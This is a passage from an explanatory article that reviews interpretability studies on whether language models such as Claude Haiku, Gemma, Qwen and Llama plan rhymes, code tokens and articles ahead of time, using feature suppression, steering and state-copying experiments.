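The interventions on Haiku don't settle the matter either, because a breadcrumb can influence later words too. The two accounts differ on whether the "rabbit" features help predict the token immediately after the line break. The published example suggests that they don't help much, since the line began with "His hunger was" whether or not the researchers suppressed "rabbit". To be certain, the researchers would have to compare how much the suppression changed the probabilities of the next word with how much it changed those of later words. A more decisive test would be to train the same model myopically and see whether it still prepared its rhymes, but that would be very expensive.

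Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, made the less demanding comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They switched off its features one at a time and measured the effect on the next token and on later ones. They also found that the features most useful for predicting tokens up to five places further ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

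However, pre-caching was important in another experiment, in which they trained tiny networks on children's stories. The loss figures imply that myopic training roughly halved the typical probability of the correct next token, although the networks still learned simple grammar.

Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way for a seemingly useless feature to arise. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions will also run at others where it doesn't help. In an Othello network, this sharing of parameters and pre-caching together explained why the network keeps some record of squares that don't affect the next legal move.

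The breadcrumbs hypothesis is a stronger objection to studies that only find a later word in the internal state than to the rhyme study, where changing the later word also changed the words before it. Even if "rabbit" first appeared at the line break as a by-product of something else, it affected how Haiku wrote the line.

### Looking for the same pattern in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released the network. They have tried it on open models instead, with mixed results.

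*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes as well as Haiku's line does, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where clues from sound and meaning together favoured it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at a single position in a new first line. In every model, adding it at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme of the second. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed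 in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, but the effect of a change at the last word of the first line is hard to interpret. The change may only alter which sound the model has to rhyme with, as if the first line had ended differently. It may also carry over some meaning, since many words that rhyme with "night" have to do with light and dark, and a change of subject would affect the whole next line. A change at the line break is better evidence, because the rhyme could be there only if the model had already moved it from the last word. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

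*Where's the Plan?* compared the two positions directly. The researchers took the internal state from a first line with a different rhyme and copied it in at one position. This is how often the second line then took the new rhyme:

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

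The test used only five pairs of first lines, but the gap is very large. Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which the internal state at the line break substantially affected the rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also read the coming rhyme from that state, but replacing it hardly affected the result, because these models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. From probes alone, a researcher would have concluded that they planned the rhyme at the line break.

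Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tried to reproduce the Haiku result using open models and the same kind of readable stand-in. It found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme for any model or pair of rhymes it tested.

The best examples still come from Anthropic's own models. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that converts a model's internal state into ordinary sentences, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 also plans to end a couplet with "rabbit". This result comes from reading the internal state rather than changing it, so by itself it is weaker evidence than the interventions on Haiku.

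### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A model could store a rhyme word early without using it to choose the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore distinguishes *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

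The study found both in a very simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually got this right, while the smallest models in the series always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in examples where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The later word therefore determines the article before it, although the plan is only one word long.

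The same models showed little backward planning on couplets. They typically began the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" became active and caused the model to attend to the first line for the rhyme sound. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, Qwen-3 14B switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the words it would have written without the change.

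Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion with another test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked 23 models, including several from the Qwen3 series, to supply the missing word. All of them restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. The results may differ because the Qwen-3 study kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden any smaller effect of the words in between.

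Some larger Qwen-3 models also prepared short phrases. A feature for "night" would become active a few words early and lead the model to write "in the night". This planning covered a few words rather than a whole line, and it occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

### Code, routes and blocks

Rhymes are an unusual case, so researchers have looked for planning in other kinds of text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. The paper found planning in 13 of them and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the rest.

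In one of the 13, the model had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Programmers count from zero, so the code has to call the second element "1". Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this part of the code. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list the wrong way.

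How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later tokens a network's computation contains before it produces the next token. This information was mostly about the next few tokens for text that followed an artificial grammar, but the amount stayed high for tokens further ahead when the text gave routes through a diagram.

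*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had already studied Blocksworld by training Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, on shortest plans for small problems. The hardest plans had six steps, enough to move only three blocks. The models solved 61% and 63% of these problems when there were six blocks. In 400 problems that the models had solved, probes could read some of the coming steps from the internal state, though less accurately for steps further ahead.

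This is weaker evidence than the rhyme study provides, because Men and colleagues didn't change a later step in the internal state to see whether the model would then choose a different earlier one. A system that follows a fixed rule could also contain information about its later moves, because the start and the goal determine them. Men and colleagues also found that the models mainly used the goal and the most recent steps, which is what a rule for choosing the next move would need.

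### Two candidates for the last word

Haiku meets both looser definitions of planning from the first section. One of its features represents a later word and shapes the words before it. The stricter definition used here also requires the model to compare alternatives by their results.

Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at the line break, but it is less clear why it chose "rabbit". If Haiku had worked out how each line might go and selected the better one, that would be planning in the strict sense. But "rabbit" may simply have been activated more strongly, because it rhymes with "grab it" and rabbits are associated with carrots. Llama 3 8B selected among possible answers to a subtraction in much the same way, without looking ahead.

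Suppressing "rabbit" shows that "habit" was available as a substitute. It doesn't show that Haiku had compared the two words, because the researchers, not Haiku, rejected "rabbit". In Sokoban, by contrast, the network itself dropped a route that ran into a wall.

Researchers could run a similar test on couplets by asking for a second line that contains no comparison, which would make "rabbit" harder to reach but still allow the word. If the "habit" features then became stronger at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, the choice of ending would depend on how the line could lead to it. If the "rabbit" features remained stronger and the line came out awkwardly, the choice would look more like association.

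*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a programming problem in which an early version of Gemma-2-2B, not trained on instructions, had features for two different continuations of a formula active at once. One continuation led to the correct formula and the other to a wrong one, and the model followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. This hints that two targets can compete without the model comparing their results.

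The rhyme study is still good evidence of working backwards from a goal. Neither a stored line nor word-by-word improvisation explains its results. A fixed rule might explain them if it had the model pick the rhyme with the strongest associations and then favour words that lead up to it.

### What the readable model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what happens in the model. They chose their published examples from the successes. These examples show that a mechanism exists, but they don't show how often Haiku uses it.

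The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the stand-in may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The corrections added in step 3 measure how much the stand-in misses, but nobody can interpret them, so they could contain an undetected comparison of possible lines.

A larger gap is that the method copies Haiku's attention without explaining it. The "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, so attention has to carry their influence to the later words, but the map can't show why a later position uses information from the line break. Maar and colleagues filled in part of this gap for Gemma2 9B, where two small components of the attention layers accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

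The interventions put Haiku into states it wouldn't reach in normal use. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually push it well below zero, and Haiku would not have come up with the inserted "green" after a line ending in "light". The 70% success rate therefore shows that Haiku can write a line that leads to a rhyme word once that word has been inserted, but not how often it chooses one in advance on its own.

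Incomplete features also weaken some of the negative results. The rules that picked out rhyme features in Qwen-3 missed many of them, so some backward planning could have gone undetected. The copying experiments in *Where's the Plan?* don't have this problem, because they replaced the entire internal state at the line break. They are strong evidence that most open models don't store a rhyme there for later use, though these models could still form a plan elsewhere in the line.
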